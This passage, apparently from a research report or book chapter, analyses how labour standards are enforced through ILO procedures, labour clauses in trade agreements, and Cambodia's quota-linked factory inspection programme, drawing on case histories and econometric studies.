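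The Conference adopted its resolution that June by 301 votes to 54, with 108 abstentions, almost a quarter of the total, according to Salidarnast's *The ILC adopted a resolution on Belarus* (2023). The resolution called on members' governments and parliaments to press Belarus to comply. The Conference had never before used Article 33 over freedom of association.

Western governments were already punishing Belarus over the election, the repression that followed and its part in the war, so they had little to add in response to the resolution. Russia, by far the country's largest trading partner, did not want to join them. The ILO adopted an action plan in March 2024 and held a round table two months later, and the Conference held a special sitting on Belarus in June 2025, but independent unions still could not operate. That September, Belarus freed the confederation's leader, Aliaksandr Yarashuk,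 along with other prisoners. The United States had negotiated the release and lifted sanctions on the Belarusian state airline in return.

### Myanmar in 2025

Myanmar's army seized power again in February 2021, and a year later the Governing Body appointed a second commission. The commission could not enter the country but took testimony from 107 witnesses. It found that the authorities had killed, tortured and jailed trade unionists and that unions could no longer function. It also found that the army was again forcing civilians to work, including as porters, guides and human shields. The national complaints body set up in 2019 had received no complaints since the start of 2021.

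The ILO also had less access to offer than in 2002. In June 2023 the military authorities told it they might consider cooperating if they could attend its meetings. But the Conference did not recognise them as Myanmar's government, and admitting them would have given them some of the legitimacy they wanted.

In June 2025 the Conference invoked Article 33 by consensus. It urged members to stop supplying the military with equipment, jet fuel and finance, according to Fortify Rights' *International Labour Organization governing body adopts landmark measures to address abuses* (2025). It also asked them to review their relations with the regime and not to send refugees back into danger. The next day, the regime's labour ministry said in response that the decision was political and would not affect businesses or workers, according to Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO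 resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025).

So far the ministry has been largely right about business. The EU has adopted at least eight packages of sanctions since the coup, including an arms embargo and asset freezes, but it still lets Myanmar's goods in duty-free. In November 2025 the European Parliament's *Political situation in Myanmar including the humanitarian crisis of the Rohingya* (2025) called on the European Commission to ensure that this duty-free access did not benefit the regime, or to suspend it. IndustriALL (2026), a global union federation, reported in June 2026 that the access was still in place and that 54% of Myanmar's clothing exports went to the EU.

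Those exports give any ILO member concerned about labour rights its main economic leverage over the regime. The EU imported about €2.8 billion of textiles and clothing from Myanmar in 2024, according to *Europe's Duty-Free Access Bankrolls Myanmar's Military Repression* (2026), an article by two union leaders in Social Europe. At the EU's usual 12% tariff on clothing, duty-free entry is worth up to about €340 million a year. If the EU ended it, factories and their roughly 450,000 workers, who earn less than $100 a month, would bear much of the loss before the army did. The EU's foreign policy chief gave this reason in 2021 for keeping the preferences.

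The union leaders reply that the military controls the foreign currency that exporters earn and can spend it on fuel for its aircraft. They want brands to leave with proper notice and severance pay. Bissinger agrees in Fulcrum that the currency rules benefit the regime, and estimates that exporters lose about 30% of the local value of each shipment. But he argues that broad sanctions would hurt ordinary people, because almost any trade supports them as well as the army. He prefers asset freezes on named individuals and support for livelihoods in areas outside the army's control. The disagreement depends on whether the army could replace the lost currency more easily than the workers could replace their jobs, which neither side estimates.

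Some companies did leave, but the best-known departures came before the resolution. H&M announced in August 2023 that it would gradually stop buying from Myanmar, and Lidl followed, according to industriAll Europe. Diplomatic isolation has not held either. DW's *Myanmar* (2026) reports that the United States has held two rounds of talks with the regime since September 2026. The United States wants action against online scam centres, the release of an American prisoner and possibly access to rare earths.

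For workers, the clearest gains are releases from detention. The EU's *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026) records that the regime freed three prominent trade unionists and labour activists in October 2025 and nine more labour activists in February 2026. The commission had asked for the release of one of the first three by name. The regime also had other reasons to look conciliatory that winter, when it held a widely criticised election. In the same statement, from March 2026, the EU condemned the regime's "continued and deliberate non-compliance" with the recommendations. The EU's *ILC114* (2026) reports that by June conditions had deteriorated further, forced conscription continued, and the ILO's planned system for recording violations was not yet operating. IndustriALL was still calling for an end to the trade preferences in late November 2026.

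### Qatar: a complaint without Article 33

Workers' delegates filed a complaint against Qatar in June 2014 over forced labour and weak labour inspection. Migrants made up more than nine-tenths of the workforce, and under the sponsorship system (*kafala*) they needed their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country. For more than three years, the Governing Body postponed deciding whether to appoint a commission while Qatar reported on its reforms. It closed the case without appointing one in November 2017, after Qatar agreed to a three-year cooperation programme, which Qatar paid for. The ILO opened an office in Doha in 2018.

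The law then changed quickly. Qatar abolished exit permits for most workers in 2018 and for most of the rest, including domestic workers, in 2020. It also ended the rule that workers needed their employer's consent to change jobs. In March 2021 it introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month for workers of every nationality.

Employers only partly complied. The ILO reported that the authorities approved more than 300,000 job changes in the first two years, and that about 13% of the workforce received a pay rise to reach the minimum wage. These changes affected practice as well as law, and were larger than any in the three Article 33 cases since 2011. But Amnesty International reported in 2021 that some employers still blocked transfers by cancelling residence permits or accusing workers of absconding. Unpaid wages remained a common complaint, and migrants still could not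 form unions.

Publicity over the 2022 men's football World Cup probably explains much of Qatar's reform. It gave unions and journalists a worldwide audience, and gave Qatar a deadline for ending the criticism. Qatar had a further reason to seek goodwill abroad after several neighbours cut off trade and transport links in June 2017, five months before the complaint closed. Some reform might have come anyway, since Saudi Arabia loosened similar rules in 2021 with no tournament approaching. The ILO's influence is clearest in the content of the reforms and in the office that helped carry them out.

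### Borrowed sanctions

In the inequality *c* < *p* × *q* × *L*, a commission of inquiry can bring *p*, the chance of detection, close to one, but *q* and *L* depend on governments with their own aims. A government that imposes sanctions bears part of the cost, while most of the benefit goes to workers abroad, so each government has a reason to leave sanctions to others. When other states have imposed sanctions partly for different reasons, the government under pressure also cannot count on compliance to end them. Myanmar's rulers were in this position after 2003.

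The ILO does control whether to close a complaint, open an office or seat a delegation. These decisions matter to governments that want acceptance abroad, as Qatar's did and, to a lesser extent, Myanmar's in the 2000s. They have mattered much less to Belarus since 2020 and to Myanmar since the coup. They are also most useful before the ILO reaches its last step. Myanmar extended its ban on forced labour to the army in the month before the Article 33 measures took effect, and Qatar agreed to cooperate while the Governing Body was still deciding whether to appoint a commission.

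## Labour clauses enforced by one government against another

The ILO can conclude that a government has broken a convention, but it relies on other governments to impose consequences. A labour clause in a trade agreement gives each government the right to challenge the other under a procedure both have accepted in advance. By February 2026, 132 of the 383 trade agreements notified to the WTO contained labour provisions (Ruda, 2026, *Regional Study Report on the Implications of the Inclusion of Labour Provisions*). Some of these agreements promise only cooperation. Most dispute procedures resemble either the US or the EU model.

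### The US and EU designs

Recent US trade agreements commit each government to bring its labour law into line with the ILO's core standards and to enforce that law, but do not require it to ratify ILO conventions. Unions and others can complain to the US Department of Labor, which investigates and publishes its findings. The US government then decides whether to ask the other government for formal talks and, if these fail, for a panel of arbitrators. If the panel finds a breach and the other government does not correct it, that government may face a fine or lose tariff reductions.

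Older US agreements were weaker. CAFTA-DR, signed in 2004, covers the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. It allowed a panel to rule on only one labour obligation, each government's duty to enforce the labour laws it already had. The treaty also capped the fine at $15 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and directed the money into a fund that could pay for better labour enforcement in the country at fault, including the government's own inspectors. The loss *L* in the inequality *c* < *p* × *q* × *L* was therefore modest.

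The older EU agreements put more weight on ILO conventions. In the agreement with South Korea, which took effect provisionally in 2011, each side promised "continued and sustained efforts" towards ratifying the fundamental conventions (quoted in Peers, 2021). Officials meet every year to review progress, and advisory groups of unions, employers and other organisations comment. If one side thinks the other has broken its commitments, it can ask for consultations and, after 90 days, take the matter to an expert panel (IISD, *The "trade-related" conundrum of the EU–Korea FTA Expert Panel*, 2021). The panel issues findings and recommendations, but neither side may raise tariffs if the other ignores them.

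The EU has since moved closer to the US model. In 2018 the European Commission promised to use the panel procedure more assertively, and later opened a single office for complaints about labour and environmental commitments. Unions in a partner country can complain to it only through an organisation in the EU. By mid-2025 the office had received two labour complaints, one about Vietnam and one about Colombia and Peru. In June 2022 the Commission announced that new agreements would allow trade sanctions, as a last resort, for serious breaches of the ILO's core principles. The EU's agreement with New Zealand, in force since May 2024, was the first to allow such sanctions.

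Ruda finds that in about thirty years of labour clauses, no government has imposed a sanction or collected a fine in a labour dispute under a trade agreement.

### Guatemala, 2008 to 2017

In April 2008 the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and six Guatemalan unions filed a complaint with the US Department of Labor under the CAFTA-DR trade agreement. They described five cases in which employers had dismissed union members and ignored court orders to reinstate them, refused to bargain, or tried to set up unions they could control. Union officers had received threats, and one had been murdered.

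The Department of Labor published its findings in January 2009 but did not recommend formal consultations, because Guatemala's government appeared willing to act. The US government requested consultations in July 2010 and a panel in August 2011. According to the International Labor Rights Forum, this was the first labour case the United States had taken to dispute settlement under a trade agreement. The United States then suspended the case to negotiate an enforcement plan. In April 2013 Guatemala promised to strengthen inspections, speed up penalties and monitor compliance with court orders, all within six months. It carried out part of the plan, and the United States restarted the case in September 2014. One arbitrator resigned before the panel reported in June 2017, more than nine years after the unions had complained.

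To win, the United States had to prove three things together:

1. Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour laws effectively.
2. It had done so through a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction.
3. It had done so "in a manner affecting trade" between the parties.

The panel unanimously ruled against the United States. It agreed that Guatemala had failed to make employers obey court orders at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers, but found that the United States had not proved "a course of inaction that was in a manner affecting trade" (quoted in *The CAFTA Guatemala Labor Panel Report*, 2017). It also found that the proven inspection failures were too few to amount to a course of action or inaction. It refused to consider several other claims because the United States had left them out of its original request.

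The phrase about trade was so damaging because the panel held that a failure to enforce the law affected trade only if it gave someone a competitive advantage. Suppose a shirt factory dismisses ten organisers and ignores an order to reinstate them. The factory gains mainly because it now has no union to bargain with, so wages rise more slowly over the following years. To prove an advantage, a foreign government would need to know what a union would have won and how much that would have added to the factory's costs. It would then need to show something similar at enough other workplaces to establish a pattern. The harm to the dismissed workers is the same whether or not their employer exports anything.

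Ruda summarises several criticisms of the ruling, including the point by Gottwald, Vogt and Compa (2018) that only the panel's chair had extensive experience of labour law. The panel cited 38 other cases, all trade disputes, and none from the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association. It also disregarded evidence of widespread violence against Guatemalan trade unionists, including what the AFL-CIO sent it in 2015, because it considered only matters that the US government had raised in its 2011 request. Different arbitrators might have accepted weaker evidence of an effect on trade, but they would still have had to apply the treaty's wording, which the United States had agreed to.

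US negotiators changed the rule in the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA). A panel must now presume that a failure affects trade or investment unless the accused government proves otherwise. The failure need only involve a business or industry whose products are traded between the parties or compete with imports from them. Under that rule, the United States would not have had to prove a competitive advantage at each Guatemalan worksite, though it would still have had to show a recurring failure.

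A complaint can have some effect without a ruling. In 2012 the AFL-CIO and 26 Honduran unions filed one under CAFTA-DR about 17 worksites in Honduras. The US Department of Labor found that employers refused to let inspectors in 33 times, and that inspectors imposed no penalty in 32 of those cases. The two governments agreed on an action plan in 2015. By 2018 Honduras had passed an inspection law with stronger penalties, increased the labour ministry's budget and hired more inspectors. But threats and violence against trade unionists continued, as did violations at some of the worksites in the complaint. The United States also paid for training and other assistance, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the threat of a dispute.

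### Korea, 2018 to 2021

When the EU's agreement with Korea took effect, Korea had ratified only four of the ILO's eight fundamental conventions. It had not ratified the two on forced labour or the two on union rights (Conventions 87 and 98). The EU raised the matter at yearly meetings from 2012, to little effect. European unions and other members of the EU's advisory group wrote to the trade commissioner in 2014 and 2016 about dismissed workers, detained union leaders and the authorities' refusal to register a union. The Commission requested formal consultations in December 2018 and a panel in July 2019.

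Korea argued that the labour commitments covered only matters related to trade. The panel disagreed, because the EU and Korea had both committed themselves to "respecting, promoting and realising" the ILO's fundamental rights, with no condition about trade. The EU therefore did not have to show that Korean employers had gained an advantage, whereas the United States had failed to show such an advantage in its case against Guatemala. *Enforceable social clauses in trade agreements with bite* notes that the panel relied on the work of the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association to decide what freedom of association required.

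In January 2021 the panel found that parts of Korea's union law broke the agreement. According to *And So It Begins*, this was the first time a panel had found one of the EU's trading partners in breach of such a chapter. On ratification, Korea had done little or nothing between 2011 and 2017, and its efforts since then had been "less than optimal", but the panel accepted the bills the government had sent to the National Assembly as enough to meet the duty to make continued and sustained efforts.

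Korea ratified three of the four missing conventions in 2021. Amendments to its union law that let dismissed and unemployed workers join company unions took effect the same year. The National Assembly had passed them in December 2020, a month before the panel reported, so the ruling cannot have caused them. The dispute may have, since it had been under way for two years. But in 2017 Korea had elected a president who had promised to ratify the conventions. The EU's case most likely made it easier for him to do what he already wanted, and to do it sooner.

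Changes in practice are harder to find. In Ruda's account, the two governments' meetings from 2021 to 2024 dealt with amended statutes, guidelines and research projects. Korea still had not ratified Convention 105, on forced labour, partly because its National Security Act punishes some offences with prison labour. In late 2022, after Convention 87 came into force, the government ordered striking lorry drivers back to work under threat of criminal penalties. A broader law, which limits the damages employers can claim from strikers, passed only in August 2025, after another change of president. These events show how the Korean state behaved, but not whether employers became less likely to dismiss organisers.

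The EU thus obtained more legal change without sanctions than the United States did with them, but this does not show that sanctions are useless. The EU mostly asked a sympathetic government to amend statutes, whereas the United States wanted Guatemala's inspectors and courts to act against employers, which is harder to achieve and verify. The EU's case was also much easier to prove.

### Comparing countries with and without clauses

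Few labour disputes reach a panel, so researchers have also looked for effects across many countries. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso (2026), in *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?*, studied 105 developing countries from 1995 to 2021. They counted how many labour topics each country's most demanding agreements covered, and classed the clauses as binding if any of these agreements had a procedure for settling labour disputes. They measured workers' rights with two indices, each with a top score of 14. The average was 8.9 for rights in law and 4.6 for rights in practice.

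A simple comparison could easily mislead, because rich countries may insist on strict clauses where workers are poorly protected, which would make the clauses seem harmful or ineffective. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a country signs a clause but has no other influence on its labour rights. They chose the share of its trade partners' agreements that had labour clauses. A country whose partners sign many such agreements with others has more reason to sign one too, so as not to lose trade to competitors.

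With this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in the depth of binding clauses raised a country's score for law by 0.59 points. Without it, the estimate was about 0.08 points and could have been due to chance, which fits the suspicion that countries with weaker protection end up with stricter clauses. The estimated gain in the score for practice was 0.13 points, which could also have been due to chance. Non-binding clauses had no detectable effect on either score.

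The instrument is plausible but imperfect. Countries in the same region often trade with the same partners and go through similar political changes. If democratic reforms across a region lead governments both to sign labour clauses and to improve their labour laws, the estimated effect of the clauses will include some of the improvement that the reforms caused.

Bazillier and Rana (2025), in *Social Clauses in Free Trade Agreements*, found a similar split using difference-in-differences, the method Ma used for ILO ratification. Legally enforceable clauses led countries to ratify more ILO conventions but had no significant effect on violations. Violations were lower where an agreement set up permanent bodies for cooperation, mainly in agreements between richer and poorer countries. However, an earlier study by Sari, Raess and Kucera (2016), which Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso review, found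 that cooperation reduced violations only in law. It is therefore uncertain whether cooperation reduces violations in practice.

Francois, Hoekman and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Trade Agreements, Development Assistance and Sustainability Goals*, found no improvement even in law. They compared developing countries that signed agreements with labour provisions between 1995 and 2010 to countries whose agreements had none. They too used a form of difference-in-differences, but weighted the comparison countries so that both groups followed parallel trends before signing.

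They applied this to eight measures of labour rights and regulation, separately for EU agreements and all others. Only one of the sixteen resulting estimates for enforceable provisions was distinguishable from zero, and only weakly. It showed workers' representation falling by about 9% after non-EU agreements. One such result in sixteen could easily arise by chance.

The same researchers found that countries whose agreements with the EU include enforceable labour provisions received about $93 million less EU aid a year than comparable countries. They suggest that donors may assume a country that accepts an enforceable commitment can carry it out unaided. If so, the EU may be cutting support for some of the governments that most need to train inspectors.

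Kamata (2016), in *Labor Clauses in Regional Trade Agreements and Effects on Labor Conditions*, looked mostly at conditions that employers control rather than at indices of rights. The study covered 136 countries from 1995 to 2011 and measured four outcomes: manufacturing workers' monthly earnings, their weekly hours, their rate of fatal injuries, and the number of core ILO conventions each country had ratified. Kamata defined a country's exposure to labour clauses as the share of its 1995 manufacturing trade that was with partners with such clauses. For example, a country that did 40% of that trade with the United States and then signed a US agreement with a labour clause would have an exposure of 0.4. One to four years later, exposure had no significant overall effect on any of the four outcomes.

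Some studies have found effects. In *Do Female Workers in Developing Countries Benefit from Labor Provisions in PTAs?*, Ahmad, Raess and Thome (2023) found that strong labour provisions narrowed the pay gap between men and women, though many countries' wage data were missing. Dewan and Ronconi (2018) found that Latin American countries increased the number of inspectors and inspections after signing agreements with the United States. This fits what happened in Honduras and suggests that labour clauses may improve state enforcement before any change appears in employers' behaviour.

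### How much the null results prove

An effect may be real even when the result could be due to chance. The standard error that Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso report implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect on practice from a loss of about 0.4 points to a gain of about 0.6, so their data are compatible with a gain in practice as large as the one they found in law. Their direct test of whether the gap between law and practice widened was significant only at the 10% level. Some of Francois and colleagues' estimates are also imprecise. For agreements outside the EU, their best estimate was that enforceable provisions raised collective labour rights by about 13% of the average score, but they could not distinguish this from zero.

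Governments rarely use the clauses, which makes a real effect even harder to detect. Suppose a formal dispute raises a country's score for practice by 3 points, a very large improvement, and one signatory in thirty ever faces a dispute. The average gain across all signatories is then 0.1 points, far too small for these studies to detect. The *q* in the inequality is also close to zero for most signatories, so employers and governments have little reason to change.

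The indices are also coarse. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso use one that gives a country 2 on a right if it violates none of the relevant ILO standards in practice, 1 if it violates one or two, and 0 if it violates three or more. A country that reduces its violations from six to three still scores 0. If Guatemala had reinstated all 74 workers in the US case, its score would probably not have moved. Kamata's figures for pay and hours avoid this problem, but they average over all of manufacturing, including firms that never export. Some countries in Kamata's data also reported fatal injury rates above 100%.

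Labour provisions can be classed as "enforceable" even when sanctions are not available. Francois and colleagues, for example, use data that class the labour provisions in the EU's agreement with Korea as enforceable, although the EU could not have raised tariffs if Korea had ignored the panel. A related problem is that Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso cannot tell whether the threat of a dispute or the accompanying technical help improved the law, because 76 of the 102 agreements with labour clauses in their data combine obligations, cooperation and a dispute procedure.

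Selection can bias these results in either direction, as it can in studies of ILO ratification. Some governments may also reform before a deal takes effect in order to qualify for it, and a comparison that starts at signing or entry into force will miss that improvement.

Given these studies, signing a labour clause is unlikely, by itself, to greatly improve the treatment of workers across a whole country within a few years. The studies cannot rule out moderate improvements, or larger ones in particular factories. They also could not measure the effect of trade sanctions, because no government in their data had ever imposed one under a labour clause.

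### Child-labour bans and teenage work

One study did find a clear effect, but it was the opposite of the one intended. Abman, Lundberg and colleagues (2023), in *Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements*, used household surveys from 101 developing countries to compare the three years before each agreement took effect with the three years after. They then compared agreements with and without provisions against child labour.

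The provisions raised the share of 14- to 17-year-olds in work by between 0.9 and 1.3 percentage points, from an average of about 15%. Primary school enrolment fell by 0.3 to 1.2 points, and secondary enrolment also fell. Work among children under 14 seemed to rise slightly, but this could be due to chance, and parents may hide illegal work from interviewers. The increase among teenagers is relative to agreements without such provisions, after which teenage work tended to fall, so part of the increase may only reflect the absence of a similar fall.

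Abman and colleagues explain the result through family income. Suppose that a government enforces a ban by fining employers who hire children under 14. An employer who risks a fine will hire such a child only at a lower wage. If *w* is the normal wage for the work and the expected fine is a fraction *t* of it, the child receives

**(1 − t) × w**

If a family's parents earn $80 a month and their 12-year-old earns $20, a *t* of 25% cuts the child's pay to $15. A 15-year-old sibling who can earn $1 an hour might then work up to five more hours a month to replace the lost $5, possibly at the expense of school. If many families do this, the extra unskilled labour lowers wages further, which reduces poor families' income again.

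The effect on the 12-year-old is less certain, because work now pays less but the family needs money more. In the model, with the normal wage held fixed, the younger child may also work more if

**s × r > 1**

where *s* is the share of family income that the child earns and *r* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to the family as its income rises. In this example *s* is 0.2, so *r* would have to exceed 5. Estimates of *r* in poor countries range from almost 0 to more than 15, so the younger child could go either way. A ban that actually kept young children out of work would have a different effect on wages. It would reduce the supply of unskilled labour and tend to push wages up, which would partly compensate their families.

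India's experience supports this explanation. In 1986 India banned some child labour and fined employers who violated the ban, and Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), whom Abman and colleagues cite, found that child labour increased. But Abman and colleagues could not test the mechanism in their own data, which do not record how each government implemented its commitments or whether it fined anyone. If fines were responsible, the effect would probably be stronger where a government risked a dispute for failing to act. Abman and colleagues found no clear difference between enforceable and unenforceable provisions, but 21 of the 29 agreements with such provisions were enforceable, which left only eight for comparison.

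Some of the increase in teenage work may have come from new export jobs rather than from the ban. The study's method controls for permanent differences between countries and between agreements, but not for differences in the kind of trade that follows an agreement. Labour clauses are more common in agreements with rich countries, whose markets may create more factory jobs for unskilled workers. Such jobs can draw teenagers out of school, as Atkin (2016) found in Mexico.

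Both explanations involve the income a family gives up when a child goes to school. Mexico's PROGRESA programme addressed this loss directly by paying parents to keep their children in school. Doran (2013) found that it reduced child labour and increased adult employment.

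## Access granted only after labour conditions are met

A government that wants a trade agreement has its strongest reason to reform before the richer partner approves the deal, because until then the richer partner can withhold access by doing nothing. Once the agreement takes effect, the richer partner must prove a breach, often before a panel, and then impose a penalty that also hurts its own importers. In the inequality *c* < *p* × *q* × *L*, the loss *L* may be the same at both stages, but *q*, the chance that a breach brings a penalty, is much higher before approval if the richer partner's legislators care about labour conditions.

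### Reforms made to win an agreement

*Ex Ante Due Diligence* (Kim 2012) found that between 1982 and 2005, US trade partners were significantly more likely to strengthen their labour protection before they negotiated or signed an agreement with the United States. The pattern was especially clear before the Trade Act of 2002, which signalled that the United States would pay more attention to labour standards. Kim argues that governments expected this attention and tried to make themselves more attractive partners.

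The timing does not prove that the prospect of a deal caused the reforms. A government that wants to open its markets may also want to modernise its labour law, and the United States may prefer partners that are already improving. Chile reformed its labour law while negotiating with the United States, but domestic pressure may have been the main reason, according to *Social Dimensions of Free Trade Agreements* (2013), from the ILO's research institute, the IILS.

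Oman's case is more convincing. Omani workers could join only "representation committees" until the US Congress and American unions objected. In 2006 the government allowed unions, though not in public services and only with at least 25 members. The IILS considers the trade agreement a key factor, alongside domestic ones. The reform also lasted. Omani unions held the first conference of their national federation in 2010, a year after the agreement took effect, and by 2020 workers had set up 270 enterprise unions, according to Ruda.

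Elsewhere the gains were less secure. Peru made it easier to strike legally, but one of the decrees meant to help implement its US agreement raised the size limit for "small and medium enterprises" from 10 employees to 100, which left many more workers outside the ordinary labour law. Bahrain outlawed dismissals for union activity before its agreement took effect in 2006, but during the protests of 2011 employers there dismissed large numbers of workers, including union leaders. The United States requested formal consultations in 2013 and was still discussing the same issues with Bahrain years later.

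The murder of trade unionists in Colombia led the US Congress to hold up a trade agreement for several years. In April 2011 the two governments agreed on an action plan, with some steps due before Congress voted and others afterwards. Colombia kept working on the plan after the agreement took effect in 2012, though unions complained of missed deadlines. By 2016 it had increased its labour inspector posts from 424 to 904 and filled 837 of them. Murders of trade unionists fell from an average of 100 a year in 2001–2010 to 18 in 2015, but violence was falling across the country in those years. Employers also switched from the sham cooperatives that the plan had targeted to other forms of subcontracting.

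The EU got Viet Nam to ratify two of the three ILO conventions it wanted before their trade agreement took effect in 2020. Viet Nam put off the most sensitive one, Convention 87 on freedom of association, and in January 2026 its officials told the EU that they were still studying it. Ratification would have been difficult for a one-party state at any time, but the EU gave up its best chance to insist when it approved the agreement.

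A government can amend a statute in the months before a vote, but it needs years to train inspectors and change what employers do. Conditions that apply only until signing therefore favour changes in law over changes in practice. The United States could have avoided this by delaying its agreements until practice improved, but workers and exporters would have had to wait for the trade. Its 1999 textile agreement with Cambodia instead made part of Cambodia's access depend on a yearly decision.

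### Cambodia's quota bonus

In the 1990s, rich countries limited clothing imports by giving each exporting country a quota. Cambodia faced no quota because it had started exporting late, and its clothing exports grew from almost nothing in 1994 to nearly half a billion dollars in 1998. American manufacturers asked for limits, and American labour groups asked their government to investigate Cambodia's factories. The American and Cambodian governments agreed on quotas for the twelve largest categories of clothing. The United States would raise these quotas by up to 14% a year if factories substantially complied with Cambodian labour law and core international standards.

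The officials met twice a year to set practical goals, which the United States used in deciding on the next bonus. They needed reliable information from inside the factories, and Cambodia's inspectors could not supply it. The average civil servant earned $28 a month, and inspectors commonly took bribes from employers. The governments therefore turned to the ILO, which had never inspected private workplaces. It hired eight local monitors, paid them well by Cambodian standards, and gave them a checklist of 156 items.

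Polaski (2005), in *Combining Global and Local Forces*, gives the fullest account of the results. She was the senior US official for international labour affairs until 2002 and had helped run the policy she was assessing. The United States granted bonuses of 9% for each of 2000, 2001 and 2002. After the two governments extended the agreement, it granted 12% for 2003 and 18% for 2004. According to The Cambodia Daily's *US Renews Cambodian Textile Pact With Cambodia*, a US official explained one of the 9% awards by saying that Cambodia had made progress but still fell short of international standards. Van Sou Ieng, who led the manufacturers' association, complained that the award was too small given the access his members had allowed the ILO.

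The bonus went to the whole country, so a factory could stay out of the inspections and still share in it. In 2001 the government responded by reserving export quotas for factories in the programme, and nearly all factories joined.

This ensured that factories admitted the inspectors, but they still did not have to act on the findings. Suppose that a year's bonus is worth $5 million in profit, shared equally among 200 factories, and that one factory correcting its violations raises the chance of the US granting the bonus by half a percentage point. The correction then raises the industry's expected profit by $25,000, but the factory's own share is only $125, which is less than almost any improvement would cost.

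Public naming gave each factory its own reason to comply. After the first inspection, the ILO published only combined results for a group of factories. It gave the factories several months to correct violations, inspected them again, and then published each factory's name and the recommendations it had acted on. Many buyers also told suppliers to show them the reports as soon as the suppliers received them. Nike began to leave Cambodia in 2000 after a BBC programme about alleged child labour at a supplier, and returned in 2002, once the ILO was inspecting.

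### What the factories changed

On their first visits, the monitors found little or no child labour and little discrimination against women. But many factories paid wages incorrectly or imposed excessive or forced overtime, and safety violations were common. Polaski used the ILO's reports to tabulate what 121 factories had done by the second inspection.

| | Nothing to correct | Corrected everything | Corrected some | Corrected nothing |
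|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 8 | 27 | 79 | 7 |
| Working hours | 21 | 31 | 26 | 43 |
| Safety and health | 0 | 0 | 117 | 4 |
| Freedom of association | 2 | 22 | 67 | 30 |

Across all subjects, 61% of the factories had acted on between one-third and two-thirds of the ILO's recommendations, and another 8% on more than two-thirds. These figures are somewhat generous because they include partial changes. Factories were least willing to change working hours, perhaps because overtime helps them meet buyers' deadlines. The programme covered almost the whole industry, so there is no group of uninspected exporters to compare these factories with.

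Employment in the factories rose from about 80,000 in 1998 to 220,000 at the end of 2004. The average wage was about $61 a month, compared with about $40 for a whole rural household. The jobs were well paid for Cambodia, but these figures don't show that the programme raised pay. Its clearest effect on wages was that factories paid more of what they already owed by law.

Polaski values the 2002 bonus at $56.4 million, which is 9% of that year's exports under quota. If those exports already included the bonus, the correct figure is 9/109 of the total, or about $52 million. Both figures are the value of sales, most of which went on cloth and other costs. Polaski estimates that the extra exports created about 13,000 jobs, which paid $9.5 million in wages that year. The first three years of inspections cost about $2.1 million, including $675,000 that the US government added to the original budget.

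She also argues that good labour conditions attracted buyers even where no bonus was at stake. Between 1999 and 2002, Cambodia's exports of quota-limited clothing to the United States rose by 45%, while its exports of clothing not subject to quotas quadrupled, from $83 million to $334 million. But quotas would produce the same pattern even if buyers cared nothing about labour conditions, because factories that reach the limit on one product will make more of another. Nike's return and a World Bank Group survey, in which buyers rated Cambodia's labour standards above those of its regional competitors, are better evidence for her argument.

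The regular consultations also changed the law. Cambodia's 1997 labour code was modern but left many procedures undefined, such as how a union could prove that it represented a factory's workers. The United States sometimes made progress on the missing regulations a benchmark for the bonus. One of these regulations created an arbitration council, which took 28 cases in its first ten months and resolved 85% of the disputes.

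### After the quotas ended

The global quota system ended on 1 January 2005, and the bonus ended with it. *Pioneering a New Approach to Improving Working Conditions in Developing Countries* (Robertson, 2020) reviews research showing that factories rarely reversed earlier improvements, even after 2005. This suggests that most had not complied only to earn larger quotas. Cambodia's exports to the United States also continued to grow, although temporary US limits on clothing from China and Viet Nam protected the country for another two or three years.

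The ILO continued its inspections under the name Better Factories Cambodia, at the request of the government and manufacturers. In 2006, under pressure from factories, it stopped publishing results for named factories, though buyers could still pay to see them. Ang, Brown and colleagues (2012) found in *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* that compliance then improved more slowly but did not fall back to its original level. According to Robertson, a co-author of that study, factories with a reputation-conscious buyer kept improving, while compliance fell somewhat in the others.

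The ILO began naming factories again in late 2013, first to buyers and then, from March 2014, on a public website. Robertson (2020), in *Lights On*, used difference-in-differences and found that compliance on 21 critical issues, which represent workers' fundamental rights, improved after naming resumed. However, the least compliant factories did not improve relative to the rest. A factory may have little to fear from publicity if none of its buyers care about their own reputations.

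One case study from Better Work, the global programme that grew out of the Cambodian one, describes a factory that monitors had inspected thirteen times in more than ten years. In 2013, as publication approached, the factory corrected 38 of 47 long-standing violations. The programme chose this example, so it is weak evidence about the typical factory, but it shows that detection alone can fail. In the inequality, *p* had been close to one for a decade while *q* × *L* remained too small.

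Average compliance rose substantially in the first decade and levelled off after about 2010. Newly inspected factories improved at almost the same pace as established ones, which Robertson takes as a possible sign of a spreading "culture of compliance". Something outside the programme, such as stricter buyers, may also have been improving all of Cambodia's factories, in which case the inspections explain less of the improvement.

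The programme did least to strengthen workers' bargaining power. The government used force against garment workers' protests in early 2014, and independent unions struggled to register. In April 2013 the ILO reported that 90% of newly registered factories employed all their workers on short-term contracts, which make it easier to get rid of a worker who organises or becomes pregnant. The inspections did not cover subcontractors, where conditions were often worse. Factories paid wages more accurately and became safer while the state continued to restrict independent unions, which helps explain why the factory reports showed progress but Ma found no improvement in Cambodia's score for collective labour rights in practice.

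### Better Work without the quotas

The ILO and the World Bank's investment arm adapted the Cambodian programme for other countries as Better Work. By 2019 it operated in Bangladesh, Egypt, Ethiopia, Haiti, Indonesia, Jordan, Nicaragua and Viet Nam. It combines inspections with training and advice. Most of these countries never had a incentive like Cambodia's quota bonus, so factories' main reward for good conditions is business from buyers that value them.

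Most of the studies Robertson reviews are favourable, including several he helped to write. Workers' own accounts of improving conditions match the inspection data, which makes it less likely that factories merely learned to pass inspections. Participation is also associated with higher exports. In Cambodia, factories that improved between their first and second inspections were less likely to close later, and productivity in the industry rose over the programme's first decade.

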